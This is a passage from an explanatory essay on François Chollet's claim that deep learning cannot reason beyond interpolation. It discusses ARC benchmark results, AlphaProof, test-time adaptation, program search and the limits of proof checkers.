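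Chollet's main evidence is ARC, a benchmark he designed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair was changed into the second, then change a new grid in the same way. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. Between 2019 and 2025, language models grew by a factor of about 50,000, but without extra reasoning at test time, their scores on the first version of ARC rose only from 0% to around 10%.

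However, scaling up usually makes the training data more varied as well as larger. Training the parabola network on x between −1,000 and 1,000 would correct its error at x = 200, though not at x = 2,000. Similarly, a huge collection of text contains many of the exceptions that show where a shortcut learned from a small dataset fails. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that a model can't use shortcuts to get the best possible score at predicting the next word, because that score requires the true probabilities of the text, but a model that scores lower can still use surface correlations.

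In 2017 Chollet predicted that no amount of data would let a deep learning model read a product description and write the software, but language models now do this. The 2025 chapter attributes their programming ability to the reuse of small programs memorised in training, which is much more than the 2017 post allowed for.

### Search, reasoning and proof checkers

Some results in mathematics are even harder to describe as interpolation. As early as July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The problems were new, so the training data could not have contained their solutions, although it surely contained many of the techniques.

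Chollet replies that systems like these are no longer just deep learning. *Future of AI* uses the term test-time adaptation for methods that search, reason at length or update their weights while working on a problem. Chollet credits such methods with the breakthrough on ARC in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $20,000. He saw the first signs of real fluid intelligence in that result. On a harder version released in March 2025, o3 scored only in the low double digits at a reasonable cost, but scores that old don't show how well current models perform.

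Explicit program search can also complement a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the harder version for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the best neural entry from the 2025 competition, the system scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

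Addition shows why writing out intermediate steps helps so much. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros, so training can cover only a small share of them. But someone adding digit by digit needs to know only 200 cases, one for each combination of two digits with or without a carry. A network could memorise all 200 and use them in a program that looks up one column at a time, which would let it add numbers of any length as long as it keeps track of which column it is on.

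Small errors add up over long procedures. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. A proof checker helps by rejecting invalid steps, but it doesn't show which valid steps are useful, so the network still has to generate the ideas.

Chollet concedes a good deal in this reply, because his original claim was about what deep learning could do with any amount of data, while the 2025 version is about what a fixed network can do without searching or reasoning at test time. His critics also have to concede that scale alone achieved little on ARC and that the large gains came from adding computation at test time. But Chollet counts a model's written reasoning as search, even when the same network writes every step and learned to do so by gradient descent. If every such success counts as something other than deep learning,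 no result from a reasoning model can refute his claim.

Checkers also work only where someone can state exactly what a right answer is. Lean can reject a false step in a proof, but no comparable program can reject a pneumonia diagnosis for being based on the hospital's scanner.
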